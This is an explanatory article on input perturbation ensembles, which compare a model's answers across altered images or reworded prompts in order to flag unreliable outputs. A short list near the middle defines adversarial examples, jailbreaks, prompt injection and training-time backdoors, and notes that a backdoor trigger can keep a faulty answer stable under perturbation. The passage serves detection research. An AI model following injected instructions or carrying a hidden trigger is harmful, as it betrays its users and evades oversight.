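# Input perturbation ensembles as detectors of unreliable or manipulated model behaviour

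## What an input perturbation ensemble is

An input perturbation ensemble is the set of answers that one machine-learning model gives to several slightly altered copies of the same input. Engineers use it to judge whether to trust the model's answer to the original. If a photograph gets a different label when it is tilted two degrees, or a question gets a different reply when it is reworded, the original answer seems fragile. Each alteration is called a perturbation, and each altered copy is called a view. Disagreement is any measure of how much the answers differ across views.

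The method helps identify which of a model's answers are unreliable. Average accuracy can't do this, because a score of 95% on a test set doesn't show which answers make up the other 5%. Kalita and Singh (2026) point out in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a radiology tool has to decide for each image whether to act on its output or pass the case to a person.

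### The procedure

There are four steps: make the views, run the model on each, compare the answers, and raise an alarm or not.

Suppose an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, labels a photograph "cat". Kalita and Singh use six mild perturbations: rotation, brightness, contrast, added noise, blur and JPEG compression. Each produces one view of the photograph, and the classifier labels all six. If it labels five views "cat" and the blurred one "fox", the share of views that keep the original label, which Kalita and Singh call label stability, is 5/6, or about 0.83. This photograph goes to a person if the operator has chosen to raise an alarm when label stability is below 0.9, but the label stands if the threshold is 0.8.

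With a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, the views are usually rewordings. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is more than 17 years older, so the correct answer is yes. GPT-3 answered no, with a probability of 92%. They then reworded the question four ways, and GPT-3 answered no twice and yes twice, each time with a probability of at least 83%. Any of these replies would have looked reliable on its own. But only half of the rewordings reproduced the original answer, and the resulting score of 0.50 is a much better guide to that answer's reliability than 92%.

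Labels either match or do not, but free-text replies are harder to compare because two of them can mean the same thing without sharing a word. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) group replies by meaning before they measure the spread. Formulas such as entropy turn the groups into one number. The response to an alarm depends on the application. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) mention declining to answer, checking an outside source, passing the question to a stronger model and deferring to a human expert.

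An input perturbation ensemble takes more computation than a single run. With six altered versions of an input plus the original, the model runs seven times instead of once. For language models the number of versions can be small, since Gao and colleagues found that rewordings beyond about five added little. The method needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial systems that return only text.

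### From cropped photographs to uncertainty

Computer vision researchers developed the method to improve accuracy. They had long enlarged their training sets with flipped, cropped or rotated copies of images, which is called data augmentation. Test-time augmentation applies the same changes to the images given to a trained model. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, cite an early example from Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, who built the 2012 network AlexNet. They cut five patches from the image, added the mirror image of each, and averaged the ten predictions. Later image networks used variants with rescaling. Averaging protected the final label from any single bad crop, but researchers made little use of the spread among the ten predictions.

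Around 2018, researchers began to study that spread itself. Murat Ayhan and Philipp Berens used it to estimate uncertainty in the classification of retinal photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues then proposed a theory in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2019). They treat a scan as one of many images that the scanner might have recorded of the same anatomy, with the patient at another angle and with other noise. So they draw an angle and some noise at random, remove both from the scan, run the network on the result, and rotate its output back. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outputs. They take the most frequent output as the prediction and use the diversity of the outputs to measure uncertainty. The random draws should match what can happen in practice. For example, a fetal brain can lie at any angle in a scan, so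 the angle is drawn from the full circle.

### Model ensembles and output sampling

Two older methods also compare several answers and are easy to confuse with an input perturbation ensemble. A language model's reply depends on the input, the model's learned parameters and chance, since the model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely candidates. Each of the three methods varies one of these and keeps the other two fixed.

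| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What differing answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation ensemble | The input | The model and its way of choosing words | The answer hangs on wording or other incidental detail |
| Ensemble of trained models | The learned parameters | The input and the way of choosing words | The training data did not settle the answer |
| Output sampling | The random draw of words | The input and the model | The model spreads its probability over several answers |

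An ensemble of trained models gives one input to several networks. Training is partly random, in its starting values and in the order of the data, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that the ensemble requires several trainings and the memory to hold several networks, whereas test-time augmentation needs only one network. For images, changing the network tests what it has learned, while changing the picture tests whether the output holds under a change that should not matter. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) gives the example of blood vessels, saying that "a vessel is a vessel regardless of image orientation".

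Output sampling means giving a language model the same unaltered question several times. Taparia and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*. The model always gave the right name, John Astin, when randomness was switched off, but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy when it was on. Output sampling can detect this kind of inconsistency. It is worse at detecting confident mistakes, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer will mostly repeat it. Gao and colleagues give the Jay-Z question as a case where resampling would have produced a score close to 1.

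The separation shown in the table is less clear in practice. An ambiguous question also makes a model's sampled answers vary, as Taparia and colleagues concede. SPUQ, the method of Gao and colleagues, rewords the input and can also change the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, so an improvement from SPUQ may not come from the rewording.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

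Researchers divide uncertainty by whether more knowledge would remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the division with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may put the odds at fifty-fifty for both. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

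The coin stands for data uncertainty (also called aleatoric), which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself. Examples are a satellite image too coarse to separate houses from trees and the question "What is the capital of this country?" (Liu, Chen and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2025). Even a perfect model could not answer that question. The Swahili word stands for model uncertainty (also called epistemic), which comes from what the model has not learned and which more training data could reduce. A network that has seen only cats and dogs has this uncertainty when given a picture of a bird. Researchers disagree about which of the two an input perturbation ensemble measures. Wang and colleagues say data uncertainty, while Gao and colleagues and *ValUES* (2024) say model uncertainty.

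### Confidence and margin

A classifier's output includes a measure of its own certainty, which requires no extra runs. The classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For example, raw scores of 4 for cat, 3 for fox and 0 for dog become 72%, 27% and 1%. The classifier's confidence is the largest probability, here 72%. Its margin is the gap between the two highest raw scores, here 1. If the cat score were 8, the margin would be 5 and the confidence 99%. A perturbation changes the label only if it moves the raw scores enough to close the margin.

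A classifier can give a senseless answer with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Gawlikowski and colleagues explain this with the example of a cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of a bird. The bird's features fit "cat" badly but may fit "dog" even worse, and because softmax must divide all the probability between the two classes, "cat" can still get most of it.

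### Measuring a detector

A detector gives every input a suspicion score, and the usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three wrong answers have disagreement scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and three right answers have 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The wrong answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

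The operator needs a threshold to act on the scores. A threshold of 0.45 flags two of the three wrong answers and no right ones. A threshold of 0.15 flags all three wrong answers but also one in three right answers, which is its false alarm rate. When bad cases are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. For example, if 10,000 prompts include ten attacks, a detector that catches nine of them with a 5% false alarm rate also raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common bad cases are.

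Taparia and colleagues compared the three kinds of variation by AUROC, using five answers for each. On trivia questions, disagreement across rewordings detected the errors of Gemma 3 27B, the larger of their two main models, with a score of 0.76, against 0.64 for output sampling. For the smaller Llama 3 8B, rewording scored 0.71 and output sampling 0.73. Ensembles of five fine-tuned versions of each model scored 0.50, the same as guessing, possibly because versions that share one base model differ too little. On school arithmetic, rewording scored 0.33 for Gemma, which means the right answers usually showed more disagreement than the wrong ones. The arithmetic result calls for some caution because the experiment counted an answer as right if its text overlapped enough with a reference answer, which is a crude rule for arithmetic.

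A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the actual rate of success, so that about 90% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right. If only 60% of them are right, the gap is 0.3. The expected calibration error is the average of such gaps over bands of confidence, from low to high. A score can rank right answers above wrong ones well and still be badly calibrated. On a standard set of small photographs, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that plain confidence separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.93, but the classifier's average confidence in its wrong labels was 80%.

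### What detectors look for

Researchers have tried disagreement as a warning sign for several different faults:

- An ordinary error is a wrong answer to a normal input, such as a fox labelled as a cat.
- A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported.
- An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data, like the bird shown to the cat-and-dog network. The model may have no right answer available.
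- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model misclassifies it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a text classifier took for a favourable one after a single change, from "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie".
- A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse.
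- A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that diverts it from its user's task.
- A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, for instance a rare phrase or a small sticker in a photograph.

Applying the method to such different faults assumes that trustworthy and faulty behaviour respond differently to small changes in the input. An attacker tunes an adversarial example to one exact arrangement of pixels or words, so a further change may spoil it. An unaltered photograph of a cat contains plenty of evidence that it shows a cat, so the model's answer is more likely to survive the change. With a backdoor, the faulty answer may instead be the more stable one, because a trigger that survives the perturbation can hold it fixed however much the rest of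 the input changes.

The assumption can fail because a model that has learned something false may repeat it under every wording, so agreement is not evidence that the answer is true. If a perturbation changes the correct answer, disagreement isn't evidence of error either. Kalita and Singh add that the extra runs are worthwhile only if disagreement provides information that the confidence and margin from a single run do not.

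## Choosing changes that keep the right answer the same

Disagreement among a model's answers is evidence of error only if the original input and every perturbed version have the same right answer. Whether a change preserves the right answer depends on the task. Mirroring a photograph of a cat still leaves a picture of a cat, but mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d". Engineers therefore have to choose perturbations separately for each use.

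### Changes to images

Geometric changes such as flips, rotations and crops move the contents of an image or cut some of them off. Changes in brightness, noise, blur and compression alter the pixel values without moving anything.

| Change | What it leaves unchanged | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Shapes, colours and textures | Left and right, which matter in written text, road signs and chest X-rays |
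| Rotation | Shapes and colours | The difference between a 6 and a 9; the corners of the picture |
| Crop | Detail in the part that remains | An object or lesion near the edge; true size, if the crop is then enlarged |
| Brightness and contrast | Positions and outlines | Differences that consist of shade or colour, such as the stain on a tissue slide |
| Added noise | Large shapes | Faint texture |
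| Blur | Large shapes | Sharp edges and thin lines, such as a hairline fracture |
| JPEG compression | Layout and overall colour | Fine detail; strong compression also adds blocky edges |

Strength matters as much as kind. A handwritten 6 survives a tilt of ten degrees but not a half turn.

### When the views themselves cause the errors

An altered copy of an image, or view, can have the same right answer as the original and still lead the model to a wrong one. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) applied test-time augmentation (TTA) to three sets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection: slides of colorectal tissue, photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of blood cells. The four models ranged from a simple linear classifier to ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters. Each view combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees and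 mild crops with changes in brightness, contrast and blur. Medeiros averaged each model's predictions over the views, excluding the original image.

With 50 views, accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. On the tissue slides, ResNet-18 dropped from 0.870 to 0.554, and a smaller convolutional network dropped from 0.881 to 0.596. The exception was ResNet-18 on skin lesions, where accuracy rose from 0.742 to 0.758.

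Medeiros measured accuracy, not error detection, but judging by the accuracy figures, these views would make a poor detector. For at least 31.6% of the tissue slides, ResNet-18's original label was right and the averaged views contradicted it. A detector that flagged every disagreement between the two labels would therefore reject more than a third of the model's right answers.

Altered views can lower accuracy through random variation or bias. Averaging cancels most of the random variation, which pushes each view's scores in a different direction, but it can't remove bias, which pushes the scores the same way on average. If each view lowers the raw score of the right class by 2 on average, give or take 3, a single view might lower it by 5 or raise it by 1, but averaging 100 views will lower it by close to 2.

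The results fit bias rather than noise. ResNet-18's accuracy on the tissue slides fell by about 43 points with a single view, so the damage came from replacing the clean image, not from averaging. With 50 views, the loss was still 31.6 points. If the views had been merely noisy, averaging that many should have brought accuracy back to roughly where it started. Medeiros writes in the abstract that the harm grows with the number of views, but the curves for the convolutional networks show a sharp drop followed by a partial recovery.

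Medeiros attributes the bias mainly to batch normalisation, a step in both convolutional networks that rescales the signals between layers. During training, the network stores the mean and spread of each signal. Afterwards, it subtracts that mean from each new signal and divides the result by that spread. If the stored mean is 10 and the spread is 2, a signal of 12 becomes +1. If blur weakens that signal to 9, it becomes −0.5, and a network that sets negative signals to zero loses it. These networks had trained only on unaltered images, so the stored values didn't fit the altered images.

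This explanation is probably incomplete. Medeiros recalculated the stored batch normalisation values from altered images. On blood cells, this reduced ResNet-18's loss from 7.2 points to 1.3 when using ten views plus the original, but on tissue slides it made the result worse. The two simplest models, which have no batch normalisation, still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells with 50 views, not much less than ResNet-18's 10.0.

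The kind of change also mattered. On blood cells, ResNet-18 scored 0.957 without augmentation. With 25 views, it scored 0.901 when only brightness, contrast and blur varied, and 0.881 with flips, rotations and crops. A blood cell has no correct orientation, so the flips and rotations can't have changed the right answer, but the network couldn't handle them.

The study's small images and training setup limit how far its results apply. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, so a 15-degree rotation changes a large share of the pixel values, and blur removes detail that a full-size scan would keep. Medeiros also trained the models from scratch without the augmentations, so large pretrained networks that have already seen flips and crops may lose much less.

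### When the model has learned to ignore the change

Training the model on flipped and rotated images, the obvious remedy, can make those changes useless for detecting errors. Training on mirrored copies rewards a network for giving an image and its mirror image the same label. If a network that learns this perfectly mistakes a fox for a cat, it will also label the mirrored fox a cat. Disagreement under flips is then zero for right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help the operator tell them apart, and the AUROC is 0.5.

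An engineer therefore needs to know which augmentations the model was trained with. A useful perturbation is close enough to the training data for the model to handle, but can still change some answers. Engineers can test a perturbation on labelled examples, where it should change wrong answers clearly more often than right ones.

A language model can also give consistent answers because it ignores the question. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models six multiple-choice tests, with each question in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, 15% to 30% of the questions received more than one answer. But four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six tests, between 22% and 27%, most likely because they picked the same option number for every question. A model that does this gives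 the same answer to every paraphrase, even though it is wrong about three-quarters of the time.

Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, Lunardi and colleagues found that the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models the correlation was +0.79. Agreement therefore means little until the operator knows the model is reasonably good at the task.

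### Changes to text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typo that a person hardly notices can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) lists 68 text perturbations, from doubled spaces to translation into another language and back. The table covers the main kinds in use.

| Change | What it leaves unchanged | What it can destroy |
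|---|---|---|
| Character edits (typos, capitals, lookalike letters) | Words that a person can still read | Names, numbers and code; without its apostrophe, "we're" becomes "were" |
| Synonyms | Sentence structure | Technical terms, since "theft" and "robbery" are different crimes |
| Paraphrase | The question, if the paraphrase is good | Numbers, units and conditions |
| Expansion into wordier text | The original content | The focus of the question; it can also add a hint or an assumption |
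| Reordering of answer options | The question and the text of each option | Options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B" |
| Changed system message (standing instructions that come before the user's question) | The user's question | The task itself, if the new message sets another role or standard |
| Masking (hiding or deleting words) | The remaining words and their order | The word that decides the answer, such as "not" |

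Swapping words tends to be riskier than misspelling them. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) altered the instructions for three classification tasks. Misspellings such as "clahsify" reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 7.7%. Word swaps, such as changing "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Estimating the emotion", reduced it by 17.4% and changed the meaning more. The experiment searched for the most harmful edits and used two older, fairly small models, so random edits to a current model's instructions should do less damage.

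As with the medical images, a model can handle a change badly even when the change keeps the meaning intact. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added five spaces, line breaks or quotation marks to both ends of multiple-choice questions. The most harmful of these lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by an average of 21.6 points across six tests, compared with 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5. A detector that used such padding on the Llama model would flag many correct answers.

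### How rewordings drift from the question

Another language model usually writes the paraphrases, and it can change the question without anyone noticing. Bentham and Srikumar (2026), in *InfiniteScienceGym*, wrote questions about scientific data from templates and had language models reword them in natural English. One template refers to experiments in which the pH "is one of" 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0. Google's Gemma 3 27B reworded this to say that the acidity "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0". An experiment at pH 4.5 would fit the rewording but not the original.

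Bentham and Srikumar checked 50 questions by hand for each of three paraphrasing models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, kept the meaning in 96% of cases. Paraphrase quality greatly affected Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy, which was 43.7% on the template questions and 41.9% on GPT-OSS's rewordings, but only 27.8% on those by Gemma 3 27B and 28.7% on those by Qwen3 4B. A detector using either of the weaker paraphrasers would have counted much of this drop as unreliability in Claude.

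Paraphrasing seems less likely to change the meaning of short requests with few conditions. In an audit for *AgentRobustBench* (2026), all 50 paraphrased requests to tool-using agents got the top score for keeping the original intent, although the reviewer was another language model, GPT-5.4.

A paraphrase can also preserve the facts but not the required answer format. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), one question asked for two terms used to describe weather. One answer option was "wind direction and amount of erosion", and its paraphrase was "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both human reviewers objected that the paraphrase was no longer two terms.

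Other paraphrases change too little. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model wrote two rewordings of each of 200 questions, the two were identical for 138 of them. Agreement between answers to identical rewordings adds no evidence. Romanou and colleagues suggest that model-written paraphrases may also make questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

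### Checking the rewordings

The usual checks on a rewording are an entailment model, a language model acting as judge, and human review. An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. Running it in both directions catches details that the rewording has added or lost. "Two boys ran home" implies "two children ran home", but the reverse fails because the children could be girls.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used all three checks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and a filter removed those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining rewording asked for exactly the same information as the original. Each rewording also had to score at least 0.75 in both directions on an entailment model. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict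 on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test.

A second judge rejected many rewordings that had passed these checks. On school arithmetic, adding GPT-5.4-mini cut the average number of rewordings per question from 8.44 to 4.37, while adding GPT-5 instead cut it only to 7.30. Faghih and colleagues conclude that stricter filtering does not change their findings. The figures barely changed for weak models, but the effect was larger for strong ones. GPT-4.1's original answer differed from its majority answer across wordings on 3.1% of questions with one judge, 2.7% with GPT-5.4-mini added and 2.0% with GPT-5 added. Drift may therefore account for between a seventh and a third of GPT-4.1's apparent inconsistency.

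Model judges also make mistakes. Tran's judge, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a model discard any rewording that would lead a new reader to a different answer, such as one that turned "8 days" into "72 hours". Their main example is a problem that gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. The printed extract of one rewording contains only questions and no measurements, and Microsoft's Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. Thakur and colleagues count this reply as an error, but if the full rewording also lacked the measurements, Phi-4 was right. They did not compare the filtering model's decisions with human judgments.

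Nobody can read every rewording in a live system before the model answers it, but people can check a sample by hand before the system goes live. Bentham and Srikumar showed with such a check that 50 questions can be enough to tell a better paraphraser from a worse one. An automatic filter can then screen the individual rewordings.

### How sensitive current models still are to wording

Rewording can reveal errors only if it still changes models' answers. Romanou and colleagues, in an October 2026 version of their paper, tried three kinds of paraphrase on multiple-choice questions. The most harmful lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 but by 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Average accuracy understates the effect because gains and losses cancel out. When Tran swapped easily confused words such as "their" and "there", accuracy hardly changed, but about fifty of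 each model's answers did.

Judgements about borderline cases change more easily. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Under three rewordings of the system message, 84% to 89% of the labels stayed the same. On a finer scale of exposure, at least 96% of the tasks stayed within one step of their original level. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites similar work on survey questions about values, in which every model remained sensitive to paraphrase and to the order of the answer options.

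Scores on creative tasks can vary even more with wording. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how far a model's invented creatures depart from familiar life, Mistral Large 4's average ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of one prompt. Some of that range is chance, because each reworded prompt had only ten responses.

Carefully screened rewrites can have little measurable effect on a model's choices. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used two model judges to screen rewrites of 285 decision prompts. Both judges had to agree that a rewrite kept the original meaning and constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording in a real way. On the 262 prompts in the final comparison, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their overall pattern of choices. This result concerns totals, so individual answers may still have changed in both directions.

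## Turning many answers into one score

An operator can average a model's answers to several views of one input to get a new answer, which may be better than the original. The operator can also measure how much the answers differ to get a score that can trigger an alarm. Kalita and Singh only compute this score, using both label stability and the change in confidence.

### Averaging the views

Averaging can raise overall accuracy while turning many right answers wrong. Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) made 30 views of each test image by combining two flips, five crops and three zoom levels. Averaging over these views raised the accuracy of the network ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 69.4% to 71.0%. But a little over a third of the labels it changed ended up wrong.

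The choice of views affected these errors. Cropping biases predictions towards small or off-centre objects, so the prediction for one picture changed from the correct label, "palace", to "dome". Among flower photographs, accuracy improved most for roses, because their petal texture remains visible in any crop. It fell most for bougainvilleas, because a crop can cut off the white stamens that distinguish them.

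To address this, Shanmugam and colleagues used labelled images to learn how much weight to give each view. On the flowers, one small network reached 92.6% accuracy with the learned weights, compared with 90.5% with the plain average. On ImageNet, the two methods differed by at most half a percentage point.

Later work has made averaging look less safe as a default. It did harm in most of Medeiros's medical tests, and *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) gives a formula for when it helps. The formula covers two-class problems in which the system averages the original prediction with one from an altered view. In terms of error rates, it reads:

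change in error = (altered view's error rate − original error rate) / 2 − (rate of disagreement) / 4

Suppose the original prediction is wrong on 10% of images and the altered one on 14%, and the two disagree on 12%. Averaging changes the error by 0.02 − 0.03, lowering it from 0.10 to 0.09. The formula uses squared error, which counts an even split as a quarter of a mistake. Disagreement helps here because the two predictions make different mistakes, but the average no longer shows how much they disagreed.

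### Splitting the entropy of the average

Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Entropy is 0 bits when one label has probability 1, 0.47 for a 90–10 split between two labels, and 1 for an even split.

The entropy of the averaged prediction has two parts, which *ValUES* writes out for test-time augmentation:

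H(Y | x) = I(Y; T | x) + E[H(Y | T, x)]

Here x is the input, Y is the label and T is the view, chosen at random. The left side is the entropy of the average prediction. The middle term, the mutual information between view and label, measures disagreement between the views. It is how much learning which view the model received would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. The last term is the average entropy of the predictions on individual views.

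The table applies the formula to three inputs with the same average prediction, (0.5, 0.5).

| Input | Predictions from the views | Entropy of the average | Average entropy within views | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B | Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| C | Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

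Input A could be a picture that is equally unclear at any angle. For input B, the model is certain in every view, but the label it gives depends on the view. A detector that used only the average would give both inputs the same score. *ValUES* treats the mutual information as model uncertainty and the average entropy within views as data uncertainty, though that interpretation doesn't follow from the algebra alone.

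Mutual information can also reveal changes that label stability misses. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on half the views and 0.55 on the other half, with "fox" as the only alternative. Every view is labelled "cat", so label stability is 1, but the mutual information is 0.17 bits.

In segmentation, a model labels every pixel of an image, so the pixels' separate scores must also be combined into one score for the image. *ValUES* compares three ways of doing this: adding up all the scores, taking the total from the small patch where it is highest, and averaging only the scores above a cutoff. In scans with a single object, the sum of all the scores mostly tracked the object's size. No method was best on every dataset, so *ValUES* recommends testing several, which takes little computation because the model doesn't have to run again.

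Some systems return a label without probabilities. The calculation then has to treat the prediction on each view as certain, so all the entropy counts as disagreement. Five views labelled "cat" and one labelled "fox" give 0.65 bits of disagreement, even if the model gave the two labels similar probabilities on every view. The same problem arises with language models that return only text.

### Grouping free text by meaning

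For free-text replies, the usual score is semantic entropy, the entropy of replies grouped by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how to group the replies. A program takes them one at a time and uses an entailment model to compare each with the groups formed so far. A reply joins a group if it and a member of that group imply each other, and otherwise starts a new group.

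The groups then serve as labels. In the version in *HalluScan* (2026), a group's probability is its share of the replies:

p_k = (replies in group k) / (all replies), and semantic entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

*HalluScan* then divides the result by the logarithm of the number of replies, so a score of 1 means no two replies agree. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instead weights the replies by the probabilities the model assigned to them, which many commercial systems don't reveal.

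*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, was sampled five times on a multiple-choice question. The correct answer was B, and the samples were D, A, B, D and C. Grouping identical answers gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and so an entropy of 1.92 bits. The paper also reports that the model showed almost no uncertainty when it first answered D, which is hard to reconcile with such varied samples if the settings were the same.

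Researchers designed semantic entropy for output sampling, but the formula works equally well on replies to different views of an input. VL-Uncertainty, for example, alters both an image and the question about it, then groups the replies by meaning.

Grouping errors can greatly affect the score when there are few replies. If five replies all mean the same thing but the program puts one in a group of its own, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.72 bits. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several automatic methods with a human rater and found that the methods agreed with the rater on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs of replies.

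Scores based on similarity avoid sorting replies into strict groups. Strict grouping would separate "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" as answers to a question about France's capital, because only the longer one implies the other. Kernel Language Entropy, by Nikitin and colleagues, treats such a pair as partly similar. It links each pair of replies with a weight of 0, 1 or 2, the number of directions in which one implies the other, and computes an entropy from the resulting network. If only replies in the same group are linked, the result equals semantic entropy.

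An approach that takes less computation uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) predicts when a speaker is about to finish by sampling several continuations of the sentence and comparing every pair of their embeddings. The usual measure of similarity, cosine similarity, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Embeddings can miss small but decisive differences, such as the "not" in "the drug is not safe".

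### Separating the effect of wording from chance

If an operator collects one reply to each of five wordings and the replies differ, the cause could be the wordings or the language model's random sampling. To distinguish the two, the operator needs several replies to the unchanged question as a control.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, built a statistical test around such a control and named it Distribution-Based Perturbation Analysis. Suppose an operator asks a model five times which year a bridge opened and gets 1932 every time. The operator then tries three rewordings, also five times each. The test compares each rewording with the original in four steps:

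1. **Null distribution.** Score the similarity of every pair of original answers. Five answers make ten pairs. In this example, a pair scores 1 if the years match and 0 if they differ, so all ten pairs score 1. For longer texts, Rauba and colleagues use the cosine similarity of embeddings.
2. **Altered distribution.** Score every original answer against every answer to the rewording, which makes 25 pairs.
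3. **Distance.** Measure how far apart the two sets of scores are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. It is a form of mutual information: how much a similarity score reveals about which of the two sets it came from.
4. **p-value.** Pool the ten answers, deal them at random into two groups of five, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of deals with a distance at least as large as the real one. If the rewording has no effect, the real grouping is just another random deal, so a small p-value is evidence of an effect.

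| Rewording | Five answers | Matching pairs out of 25 | Distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1932 five times | 25 | 0 bits | 1 |
| Second | 1932 three times, 1934 twice | 15 | 0.24 bits | 0.22 |
| Third | 1934 five times | 0 | 1 bit | 0.008 |

Ten answers can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. For the third rewording, only two of these splits separate the years completely, a proportion of 2/252, or 0.008. For the second rewording, 56 of the splits put both 1934s in the second group, so the result could easily be chance. Asking the original question and the second rewording only once each would have shown a changed answer two times in five, with no sign that the change could be chance.

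Testing several rewordings raises the chance of a false alarm. With three independent tests, each with a p-value limit of 0.05, the chance of at least one is about 14%. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests and gives 0.017 here. The third rewording's p-value is still below that limit. Four answers per wording would have been too few, because the smallest possible p-value would be 2/70, or 0.029. A test of three rewordings therefore needs at least five answers for each of the four wordings, including the original, or 20 runs of the model.

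Variation in the original answers weakens the evidence. If one of the five original answers had been 1934, the p-value for the third rewording would have been 0.048, which is above the corrected limit.

The test can also miss changes in the answers. Suppose the original question produces 1932 and 1934 equally often. In a large sample, about half the original pairs match, and so do about half the pairs in the altered distribution, whatever the mix of those two years in the new answers. The test would therefore miss a rewording that made the model answer 1934 every time. Rauba and colleagues warn more generally that the test detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores.

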